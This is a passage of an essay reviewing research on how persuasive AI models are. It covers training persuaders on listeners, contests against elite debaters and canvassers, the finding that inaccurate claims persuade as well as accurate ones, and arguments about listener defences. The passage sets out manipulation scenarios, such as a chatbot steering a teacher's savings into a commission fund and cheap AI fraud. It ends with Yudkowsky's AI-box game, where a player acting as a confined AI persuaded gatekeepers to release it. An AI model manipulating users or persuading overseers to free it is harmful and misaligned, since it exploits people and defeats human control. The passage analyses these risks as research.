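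Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, in which they reused data to get around the shortage of listeners. They first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text. They then fine-tuned it on arguments that Anthropic had collected for its 2024 study. Finally, they paired those arguments by claim and trained the model to prefer the one in each pair that had moved readers more. They tested texts from each stage on 835 Americans. Fine-tuning on the arguments made the texts more persuasive by 0.3 standard deviations, but the final stage, which used the data on which arguments had moved readers more, added almost nothing.

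That stage added little new information, since it drew on the same arguments as the one before. The test could also have missed a useful improvement, because with about 175 people in each group it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (6 points in the example above). GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with most other research and is a reason for caution about the experiment's other results.

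This result also seems to conflict with the British one, where imitation added little and the reward model added more. The models' starting points may explain the difference. A model just trained on conspiracy websites has a lot to learn from ordinary arguments, while a model that already chats competently may have much less.

### Simulated listeners

Because people are slow, noisy and expensive to train against, developers can use a language model to play the listener, as Wei and colleagues did with their juror. A simulated listener answers at once, doesn't get tired, and can start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. It can also give more detailed feedback than a person would. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates a reward at every turn from the probabilities that the simulated listener assigns to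 possible answers. This helps show which replies made the difference, a long-standing problem in training on conversations. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a system that trains a persuader on simulated donors and deducts reward when a donor agrees to give and then backs out. Such retractions became less frequent, and donations went up slightly.

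A persuader trained on simulated listeners may learn to persuade only them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) checked how closely simulations follow real people. GPT-5 argued with human listeners, who rated their belief after every message. The listeners fell into two groups of similar size. One group's beliefs barely changed, while the other's changed a lot early on and then partly reverted. An average over both groups would describe hardly anyone. Language models given only instructions to act as listeners did not reproduce these patterns.

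Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener with explicit beliefs. For instance, its belief that social media make people stupid depends partly on its belief that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into separate points, and each point changes the beliefs it concerns. Those changes spread to related beliefs by the rules of probability, and a language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. GPT-5.4 read samples of the conversations and scored how human each listener seemed, out of 100. The new listener scored 81, ordinary simulated ones about 64, and actual humans 80. This mainly shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the new listener from a human. It doesn't show that an argument that persuades the simulation would persuade a person.

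Another approach is to train against many kinds of listener, in the hope that real people resemble some of them. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, who assembled the Old Bailey trials into a dataset, used equations from psychology and economics to define how different listeners respond to evidence. One of these equations, which comes from the economist David Grether, can be written for two possibilities as

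new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β.

When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence. Take a juror who starts with a 10% probability of guilt, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Under Bayes' rule, the probability rises to about 31%. If only β is 0.5, the juror underreacts and ends at about 18%. If only α is 0.5, the juror gives too little weight to the starting probability and ends at about 57%. The same evidence therefore affects these jurors very differently, and a persuader trained only on perfect reasoners may be badly prepared for the others.

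Cheng and colleagues trained small models against a mixture of simulated decision-makers, and these models changed beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian ones. The gain held up when the listener was GPT-5-mini, which is some evidence that training against varied simulations transfers to an unfamiliar language model, though not necessarily to people.

A simulated listener is in effect another reward model that developers can use as often as they like. If its reactions correlated at only 0.3 with those of real people, even the draft it ranked best out of a million would gain about 2.9 points under the earlier assumptions. Reinforcement learning could gain more, because it isn't limited to drafts the model would already have written. It could also make larger errors, by moving towards replies unlike any the simulation was checked on. With simulations, developers can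 run many more training steps for each human listener they recruit, but they still need people to test whether the training made the model more persuasive.

### Data from products

Companies with popular chatbots have another source of listeners in their own users. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. 6,300 people per version is a tiny fraction of such a company's users. The company can give two versions of a model to random groups and compare the results, as websites already do to test the colour of a button.

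An AI company can't easily tell whether its chatbot changes what users believe. Users don't rate their agreement with a policy before and after each chat, and if the company asked them to, only the few who felt like answering would respond. It can see whether they press thumbs-up, come back the next day or pay for a subscription. A model trained on those signals will get better at producing them, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. It may do so by flattering users or by being useful, but neither is the same as being able to change someone's mind about immigration.

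The bottleneck is much smaller when people do what the company wants inside the product. A shopping assistant's developer learns within minutes whether the customer bought the more expensive kettle, and a fundraiser's chatbot records every donation. Purchases and donations are also better measures of persuasion than a questionnaire, because the listener has spent money. If repeated training on real people produces a much stronger persuader anywhere, it is more likely to happen in sales than in politics. The improvement might still be narrow, since a system that gets better at selling kettles may not get better at persuading customers to do things they have reasons to refuse.

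### More than one round

None of the studies described here ran several rounds of training a system on human listeners, testing it on new ones and retraining it on the results. Wei and colleagues ran up to 200 training steps, all against a model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had enough listeners for a second round but used them to answer other questions. Companies may have gone further without publishing it.

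The closest thing to repeated rounds on new people involved human persuaders. Before comparing people with AI, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and kept the most persuasive at each stage. Those selected later moved listeners by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people chosen at random. But a tournament only finds people who are already persuasive, and a training loop is supposed to produce skills that no earlier version had.

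The gain from the first round is therefore a poor guide to the gain from the tenth. Suppose the first round adds 2.3 points, as the reward model did with the open Llama models. If every later round added as much, ten rounds would add 23 points, and the optimisation argument would look strong. If each round added half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 4.6 points, and the later gains would soon be hard to detect. With the same assumptions as before, developers would need about 1,200 listeners per version to confirm the first gain, but about 75,000 to confirm the fourth, of 0.3 points. A company with a popular chatbot has that many users, but a university would struggle to recruit that many paid volunteers.

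## How AI compares with expert human persuaders

AI models already on sale might be more persuasive than people, even without repeated training on human listeners, because persuasiveness also rises with general ability. Researchers have tested this by giving AI and people the same persuasion task, and until 2025 their results were mixed.

### The record up to 2025

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that the person would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human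 opponent who lacked them. When GPT-4 lacked them too, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them. Salvi and colleagues withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The study therefore doesn't conflict with the British experiments in which personalisation added little. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage and its human opponents wrote more.

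Comparisons with experts favoured AI slightly or not at all. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested single messages on three divisive American issues. GPT-4's messages moved readers 2 to 3 points further than messages by professional political consultants, and nearly all of the advantage came from right-wing positions. In *This House Debates AI*, the open model Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Raters judged the quality of the debating, so the win rate doesn't measure whose arguments changed more minds.

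*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is less than half a point on a 100-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The difference was not statistically significant.

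That average covers very different experiments, and their results varied much more than chance would explain. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025. When Hölbling and colleagues took the model, topic and format into account together, conversations favoured AI by about half a standard deviation more than single messages did. They warn that an analysis with so many factors and only 12 comparisons may fit patterns that aren't real. Their null result is good evidence that AI had no general advantage in those older studies, but little evidence about how a 2026 model would do in a long conversation.

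### Four groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested newer models in the four experiments introduced earlier, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The models were two versions of Claude Opus, two OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The researchers didn't train any of them to persuade, and in the first three experiments only instructed them to argue with facts and evidence.

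Those three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted listeners' attitudes, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
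| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals they would argue most persuasively, and every other group argued the same ones. They had three weeks to prepare. The best performer won £1,000, and each debater earned a bonus for every conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The canvassers had less time to prepare but far more experience, with a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

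The elite debaters, the most persuasive human group, moved listeners 3.6 points further than random laypeople did. The AI moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

An average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, while the AI's effect in those experiments was 13.9. This is weaker evidence about any single debater than it seems, because each held about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If listeners' final ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for their first ones, luck alone would typically shift a debater's average by about 3.5 points. The researchers' method accounts for this by pulling each estimate towards the group's average. Real differences within a group were small, with a standard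 deviation of about 0.7 points across the groups, so someone as persuasive as the AI would be very unusual among people like these.

The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners the researchers examined. Its lead was larger among listeners who started out less favourable to the proposal, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale.

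Trying to compete with the AI on facts does not seem to explain why the humans lost. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

Listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but the evidence so far suggests that the AI would have been just as persuasive if they had. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three-quarters of GPT-4's opponents guessed that it was an AI. People who thought they had faced an AI moved further towards its view, although they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good.

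A more serious objection is that the experiments made people persuade by typing. Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can read someone's expression and show that they care. In the experiments, they couldn't paste in prepared answers, and they couldn't start typing until the listener had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that these rules, which kept AI-generated text out of the human conversations, may have slowed people down. They also note that everyone was talking to a stranger, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the groups tested.

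### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at board games by playing against programs that beat the best humans. If persuasion works the same way, the AI's lead might be temporary, because human persuaders could copy what it does well. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 returned.

These debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each listener's views had changed, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Then they argued the same proposals again in new conversations, with the same incentives.

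The coaching changed how they argued. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement could be chance. The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is higher than the figure in the table because it uses only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment, while the table uses an average over three experiments.)

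Eight hours is a short time to change habits built up over nearly nine years of competitive debating, and a longer course might do more. The debaters' increase of 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, took them from about 3 to about 4.6. The AI made about 37, and nobody can type fast enough to match that in a quarter of an hour.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. If the AI won because it wrote more and faster, it should lose its lead when limited to human length and speed. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues included an AI with those limits alongside the coached debaters.

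The delay was easy to add, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

target = (debaters' average − share of conversations done × model's average so far) ÷ (share still to do).

For example, suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model averaged 61 over the first half of its conversations. Its target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words, which would bring its overall average down to 51. The slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words and 92 seconds per reply.

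The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one. It was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The changes in listeners' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

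The researchers limited length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Long, instant replies carry more information, but they may also leave listeners less time to think of objections. The slowed AI was still instructed to argue with facts, which might suit long replies better than short ones, so different instructions might have given it a lead even at human speed.

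An AI with no special training, writing short messages at typing speed, tied with elite debaters who had 16 hours of paid preparation. A campaign would struggle to hire many people that good, but it could run the AI in thousands of conversations at once.

### Why the number of claims seems to matter

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared claim density across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, on a scale where each doubling of claims counts equally. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did.

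They suggest three possible reasons. Each claim might persuade listeners a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or listeners might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each item. Listeners have good grounds for changing their minds if the ninth argument answers their actual worry, but not if they are just impressed that there were 37.

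The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters about 4.6, yet they were equally persuasive. Either people do something else that makes up for having fewer claims, or a claim squeezed into a 55-word message persuades less than one with room for an explanation. Slowing the AI also changed more than the number of claims in the conversation, so the researchers didn't isolate the effect of that number.

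### True and false claims

The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If listeners discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

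After each conversation, listeners rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost useless as a guide to the partner's accuracy. Their correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation.

This isn't very surprising, because someone who reads that a similar policy cut costs by 12% in Denmark can't tell from the sentence whether the figure is right. They would have to look it up, and participants had little reason to do that in a study about a policy they had no control over. The result shows that people don't notice false claims during a conversation like this, but they might still find them if they checked.

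Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if listeners can't tell the difference, the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audience.

### Real money

Some of the same researchers had previously found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the AI's advantage might have disappeared once listeners had something to lose.

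For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Listeners talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about something else. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice, a technique that had worked in earlier research on behaviour.

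Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per listener and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. More of its listeners gave something, and those who gave were more generous. (The first version of the paper, from June 2026, put the lead at 10.8 points of the bonus. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes that figure in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*.)

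Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had persuaded them, including whether it had stirred their emotions and helped them plan to give. Because the AI had instructions to use only one technique, these ratings may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

The listeners gave up real money, but the amount was tiny and they had only just received it. AppcoUK's donors had given the charity an average of about £36 each. An AI that can persuade someone to give up 21 pence of a bonus might not be able to persuade them to make a monthly payment. Most people also already approve of giving to Save the Children, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI could get people to act against their own interests or values.

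### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again. They had not preregistered this follow-up by publicly recording a plan beforehand, but they used the same statistical methods as before. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions again, a median of ten months after their conversation, the effects had mostly disappeared.

| | Immediately | Months later | 95% interval |
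|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on attitudes | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders' effect on attitudes | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI remained 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans. Listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the listeners gave this time.

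Changes in attitude seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 British experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study that followed listeners for ten months, about 14% of the AI's effect remained at the end, whereas almost nothing would have remained if the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month. The two studies used different models and listeners, so the comparison is rough, but a small part of the change may last.

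Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain by listeners telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. That is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but some of the 11 points that faded may have been politeness. Politeness wouldn't explain the AI's lead over humans, however, since both groups of listeners had the same reason to be polite.

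Nobody has yet tested whether a second or tenth conversation restores the effect or adds to it.

### What each argument gains

The most useful result for the optimisation argument is that the best human persuaders were not at the limit of what is possible, at least in typed conversation. The argument also requires that training reward manipulation, which the evidence partly supports. If true and false claims persuade equally well, training a model to persuade rewards neither accuracy nor lying, but it would reward producing claims faster than anyone could check them.

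The AI beat the expert debaters by giving listeners more to read, and it lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed. The experiments therefore don't show a superhuman skill at finding the right words. There is also a limit to how much listeners can read. If a typical conversation contained six AI replies of 294 words, a listener reading 240 words a minute would spend about seven of the 14 minutes reading. Across the debaters, the slowed AI and the normal AI, each doubling of claims went with roughly 2 extra points. Another doubling would fill the whole conversation with reading and leave no time to reply. More volume can therefore add a few points to the AI's effect, but it can't make the AI overpoweringly persuasive. That would take better claims, a different method, or many conversations with the same person.

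People who make the listener argument can point out that these listeners were all paid volunteers who could end the conversation after the second exchange. The listeners mostly responded to what looked like facts and reasons, and most of the change wore off. Tadepalli accepts that AI beats experts in studies like this one but denies that it can make people listen.

But listeners' own judgement of what they heard gave them little protection, contrary to another part of the listener argument. They couldn't tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. Disagreeing at the start didn't protect them from the AI's advantage, and knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among better-informed listeners and 7.0 among less informed ones. So far, choosing whether to listen looks like a stronger defence than judgement during the conversation.

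Clark concludes from the experiments that whoever controls persuasive AI can change society. That follows most directly if only one side has it. If two rival campaigns use equally good systems, their advantages over human persuaders largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply both campaigns, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A small charity could also gain, since it could afford an AI that persuades better than the professionals its larger rivals employ. In each case, the size of the advantage depends on the audience the AI reaches.

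## The argument that the listener decides

People who doubt that AI could become overpoweringly persuasive often say that the listener decides, but they mean several different things by it. Suppose a company sets up a chatbot to get a retired teacher to move her savings into a fund that pays the company a commission. She might never open the chat. She might distrust it, or think the pitch through and find the flaw. Her answer might depend so much on her mood and circumstances that the chatbot's skill hardly matters. Or she might understand the pitch completely and still refuse to risk her savings. Each of these is a separate claim about what limits persuasion, and a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

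### Refusing to listen

The simplest claim is that a persuader needs attention and people can withhold it. Simon and Tadepalli both rely on this when they doubt that AI's success in the laboratory gives it much power outside. One sceptic compares a persuader strong enough to defeat a particular person to a psychoactive drug, which is dangerous but avoidable. If someone forces you to take the drug, the force is a separate and probably worse problem. But the sceptic adds that AI may become hard to avoid in practice.

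People also give a chatbot their attention for other reasons. The teacher opens the chat because her boiler is leaking, gets good advice, and goes on to ask about her savings. She chose to have both conversations, but that doesn't mean she chose to believe in the fund, just as agreeing to hear a sales pitch doesn't mean agreeing to buy. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that once people trust a chatbot, their protection depends on whether they notice that something is off and care enough to look into it. If the teacher refused to listen to the chatbot, she would also lose the boiler advice.

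A developer can also make users want to listen, as with Barnes's companion bot or any product trained on whether users come back. A user who returns every evening still chooses freely each time.

Still, the teacher's evenings are limited, and every other app and person in her life competes for them. A chatbot that keeps steering the conversation towards funds may lose her to one that doesn't. That limits how hard a popular product can push, but only if she notices the pushing, and one sentence about a fund in a month of good advice is easy to miss. Withholding attention should therefore protect people well against strangers but much less against products they already use. Field evidence can show how often people ignore a persuader, but it is less informative about what happens once they have started listening to one.

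Some people seek out a persuader. Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, an interview with a philosopher at the University of Sussex, covers his idea of "rationalization markets", in which people who already want to believe something reward whoever supplies a justification. A chatbot could supply justifications more cheaply than any newspaper columnist. These listeners are deciding, but that doesn't protect them from error. It does restrict the persuader, who has to offer the justifications they want and will find it easier to strengthen their beliefs than to replace them.

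### Checking speakers and claims

*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by the psychologist Dan Sperber and six co-authors, gives the best-known account of how listeners protect themselves. If listening usually harmed listeners, they would have stopped doing it, and speakers would have had no reason to talk. Communication has survived, so listeners must have ways to avoid most of the harm. They can check the speaker, who may be incompetent or may not wish them well. They can also check whether the claim fits with what they already believe. If it doesn't, they can reject the claim, or trust the speaker enough to change the older belief.

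Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, took this further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. He compares human communication to diet rather than to an arms race between deceivers and deceived. An animal that eats almost anything has to be more careful with new foods than one that eats a single plant, and he thinks people likewise became more careful as they became open to more kinds of message. On his account, people whose more sophisticated checks are disrupted by tiredness or pressure fall back on rejecting what they hear, so trying to wear listeners down should make them harder to persuade.

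In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that vigilance makes people inherently hard to influence, so there may be a limit to how far any technology, including AI, can persuade them. McKenna also quotes Bai and co-authors, who tested messages written by GPT-3 and wrote that success lies "ultimately in the hands of the person receiving the persuasive appeal".

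McKenna surveyed studies in which AI persuaded about as well as people did, and doubted that it would ever do significantly better. AI later beat the elite debaters, which counts against that doubt, but listeners' vigilance could still stop any persuader from moving people much further.

A deeper problem is that these checks evolved for human speakers. Readers reasonably take a 600-word reply to a stranger's question as a sign of care, because writing it takes a person part of an evening, but a chatbot produces one in seconds. Human liars also have to keep their story straight among people who compare notes, and they risk losing friends. Chatbots don't face the same pressure, because they talk to each person alone and have no friendships at stake.

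Vigilance also relies on a speaker's record, which is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. The teacher has good reason to expect honest advice from a neighbour who has given it for ten years, because people's characters change slowly. But a company can change its chatbot's instructions overnight, and ten years of honest advice about boilers wouldn't reveal the change.

People can learn. Companies have reputations, and a scandal over bad financial advice would make users more careful. People can also check a claim against what they already know, and this works the same way whoever is speaking. If the chatbot told the teacher that her old school had never existed, she wouldn't believe it. But a claim about the charges on a pension fund conflicts with nothing she knows, so she couldn't reject it on those grounds.

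A cruder defence is to ignore arguments and ask only whether the speaker seems to be on one's side. Some writers suspect that many people already do this. It would defeat a persuader that relied on long lists of facts, but it would also make people reject good arguments and leave them vulnerable to anyone who can imitate their side, which language models do easily.

### Rebuilding ideas in one's own mind

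The philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody can put an idea into another person's head. In a passage from *The Myth of the Framework* that appears in Taking Children Seriously's *Karl Popper on the growth of knowledge*, he denies that there is any "instruction from without the structure", meaning that information doesn't simply flow in through the senses. The physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that people instead guess what someone else means, criticise the guess, and guess again, and that most first guesses are wrong. On this view, the teacher has to build her own opinion of the fund from the chatbot's words rather than absorb one, and she can reject any part that fails her criticism.

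This is a minority view. Swann (2009) complains in *Popperian selectionism and its implications for education* that few people in education will accept that learners create all their new ideas themselves, and that most academics refuse to take the theory seriously.

Neither Popper's passage nor Deutsch's is about AI persuasion. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 post by a follower of both, is closer to the topic, but in it the AI is the one being persuaded. Its author argues that people can't upload knowledge into a truly intelligent machine, and can only offer it ideas to consider and persuade it to recreate them for itself. The author also argues that humans can already create any knowledge that can be created, so no AI can be a higher kind of thinker, and that AIs would be no more dangerous than evil humans.

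If that is right, someone arguing with an AI faces an equal in kind, but one that knows more can still mislead them. One person can sell another a bad car, for example, because he knows about the faulty gearbox and the buyer doesn't.

People who rebuild ideas in their own minds can still reach false conclusions if someone else has selected the information they work from. If the chatbot tells the teacher only the true facts that favour the fund, as in the bus lane example, she can guess, criticise and guess again, as Deutsch describes, and still conclude that she should move her savings.

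The 2017 post itself accepts that some ideas resist criticism. It mentions Deutsch's "static memes", which spread by disabling people's ability to question them, and says they can cause bias and self-deception. A company that repeatedly trained a model on persuasive success would in effect be searching for such ideas, and the theory gives no reason to think the search would fail.

Followers of Popper argue that such ideas can't win completely. A propagandist wants to spread a message unchanged and protect it from criticism. To attract people, the message has to look consistent and seem to solve their problems, which gives critics something to attack. If the propagandist rewrites it to meet one criticism, the new version has consequences that nobody can fully foresee, and some of them will draw new criticism.

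Even if this is correct, it shows only that a propagandist can't guarantee success. An ideology may take fifty years to lose its followers, and a company that only needs the teacher's signature has succeeded even if she sees through the argument the next day. An AI can also give each listener whichever version of the message meets their objections, though listeners who compared theirs would find that the versions conflicted.

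McKenna's main worry is that a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss public questions. This could happen even if every argument were honest and AI were no more persuasive than people. Listeners would still make up their own minds, but mostly from arguments those few actors had supplied. The worry is compatible with Popper's view but doesn't depend on it.

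### A low ceiling on skill

Sceptics who think persuasion is more like noughts and crosses than chess argue that the task itself limits what skill can achieve. They point out that persuaders work in a noisy world, on people who push back. Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, which may mean that they were the right person at the right moment. In sales, beyond a fairly low level of skill, the best predictors of success are said to be finding the right customers and making many attempts. On this account, hypnosis works mainly because the subjects want it to.

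Noise makes skill matter less in a single conversation. Suppose an AI and an elite debater each talk to one listener chosen at random. On average the AI does 4.6 points better, as in the policy experiments, but listeners' final ratings vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The difference between the two results then has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 points, so the AI does better only about 59% of the time. Some of that variation comes from people answering questionnaires inconsistently, so the AI's true chance of doing better is probably a little higher. In chess, a 59% score corresponds to a rating lead of about 60 points, an ordinary gap between two grandmasters, whereas the best chess programs are several hundred points above the best humans.

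If each of them talks to 1,000 listeners, the noise in the difference between their averages shrinks to 21 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.7 points, and the AI wins practically every time. The ceiling is low for a persuader with one attempt at one person, such as a salesman with a single client, but in a campaign of a million conversations, the noise averages out and the 4.6-point difference remains.

The remark about sales also counts against the sceptics. If success comes from finding the right customers and making many attempts, an AI can do both far more cheaply than a person. It can also look for people who want to be hypnotised.

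History is not much better evidence for a ceiling on persuasive ability. Some would cite Lyndon Johnson as an example of extraordinary political talent. Even if humans vary little in ability, that is weak evidence about machines. The fastest human at long multiplication was never very far ahead of the second fastest, but calculators are far faster than both. Clark calls the results of the comparisons with expert humans "definitive", but they are still compatible with a ceiling somewhat above the best of those experts.

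Some critics of the sceptics accept that mass messages can't persuade very much, because one message has to suit everybody, but they don't think the same limit applies to private conversations. They imagine a politician who spends 15 minutes alone with each voter and keeps bringing up, unprompted, things the voter already believes. Later the politician makes a vague public speech, and each voter hears their own opinions in it. So far, the small effects of personalisation in the British experiments count against this view.

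The same critics point out that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that a persuader could exploit this. When the teacher thinks about risk, she prefers her old account to the fund. When she thinks about inflation, she prefers the fund. If the chatbot raises inflation in March and risk in June, she may switch both times and pay a fee for each, ending up back in her old account with less money. Each switch would be her own free decision, made while she was thinking about the concern the chatbot had chosen to raise.

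### Acting against one's own interests

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They expect the same of forecasting events such as elections. They suspect that skilled people are already close to what is possible at both tasks.

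They also complain that tests of AI persuasion tend to leave out self-interest. Some only measure whether people believe a claim, which requires no sacrifice. In others, researchers ask people to give a bonus to charity, which many do gladly without persuasion. The later experiment with Save the Children has the same feature, so the AI's lead over the canvassers doesn't refute the prediction.

Even if the prediction comes true, it could be little comfort, because trained humans can already talk people out of their life savings. Most people are protected from skilled fraudsters because the fraudsters' time is expensive. Suppose a fraudster succeeds with 1 person in 200, and each attempt takes two hours that he values at £15 each. Each victim costs him £6,000 in time, so he leaves poorer people alone. An AI with the same success rate, at 10p an attempt, would cost £20 per victim, which would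 make almost everyone profitable to target.

It is also hard to define acting against one's interests. If the chatbot convinces the teacher that the fund is safer than her account, she moves her money because she thinks it's good for her. If her beliefs at that moment define her interests, she is acting in them, as is almost every victim of fraud, so the prediction could hardly fail. Judging by outcomes instead would mean that everyone who makes an unlucky investment has acted against their interests, even if nobody persuaded them. A usable test has to compare her choice with what she would have chosen if she had known what the chatbot left out, or with a record of what she wanted before they talked.

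### Listeners who have resolved to refuse

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a game to test people who were sure they could keep a dangerous AI locked up. He played an AI confined to a computer, and his opponent played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They typed to each other for at least two hours. Yudkowsky couldn't offer payment or anything else of real value. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking to him. Both players agreed never to reveal what they had said.

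Yudkowsky won the first two games, and both opponents confirmed publicly that they had let him out. Several people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could do the same to them. He played three more games, won one, lost two, and stopped. He later wrote that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

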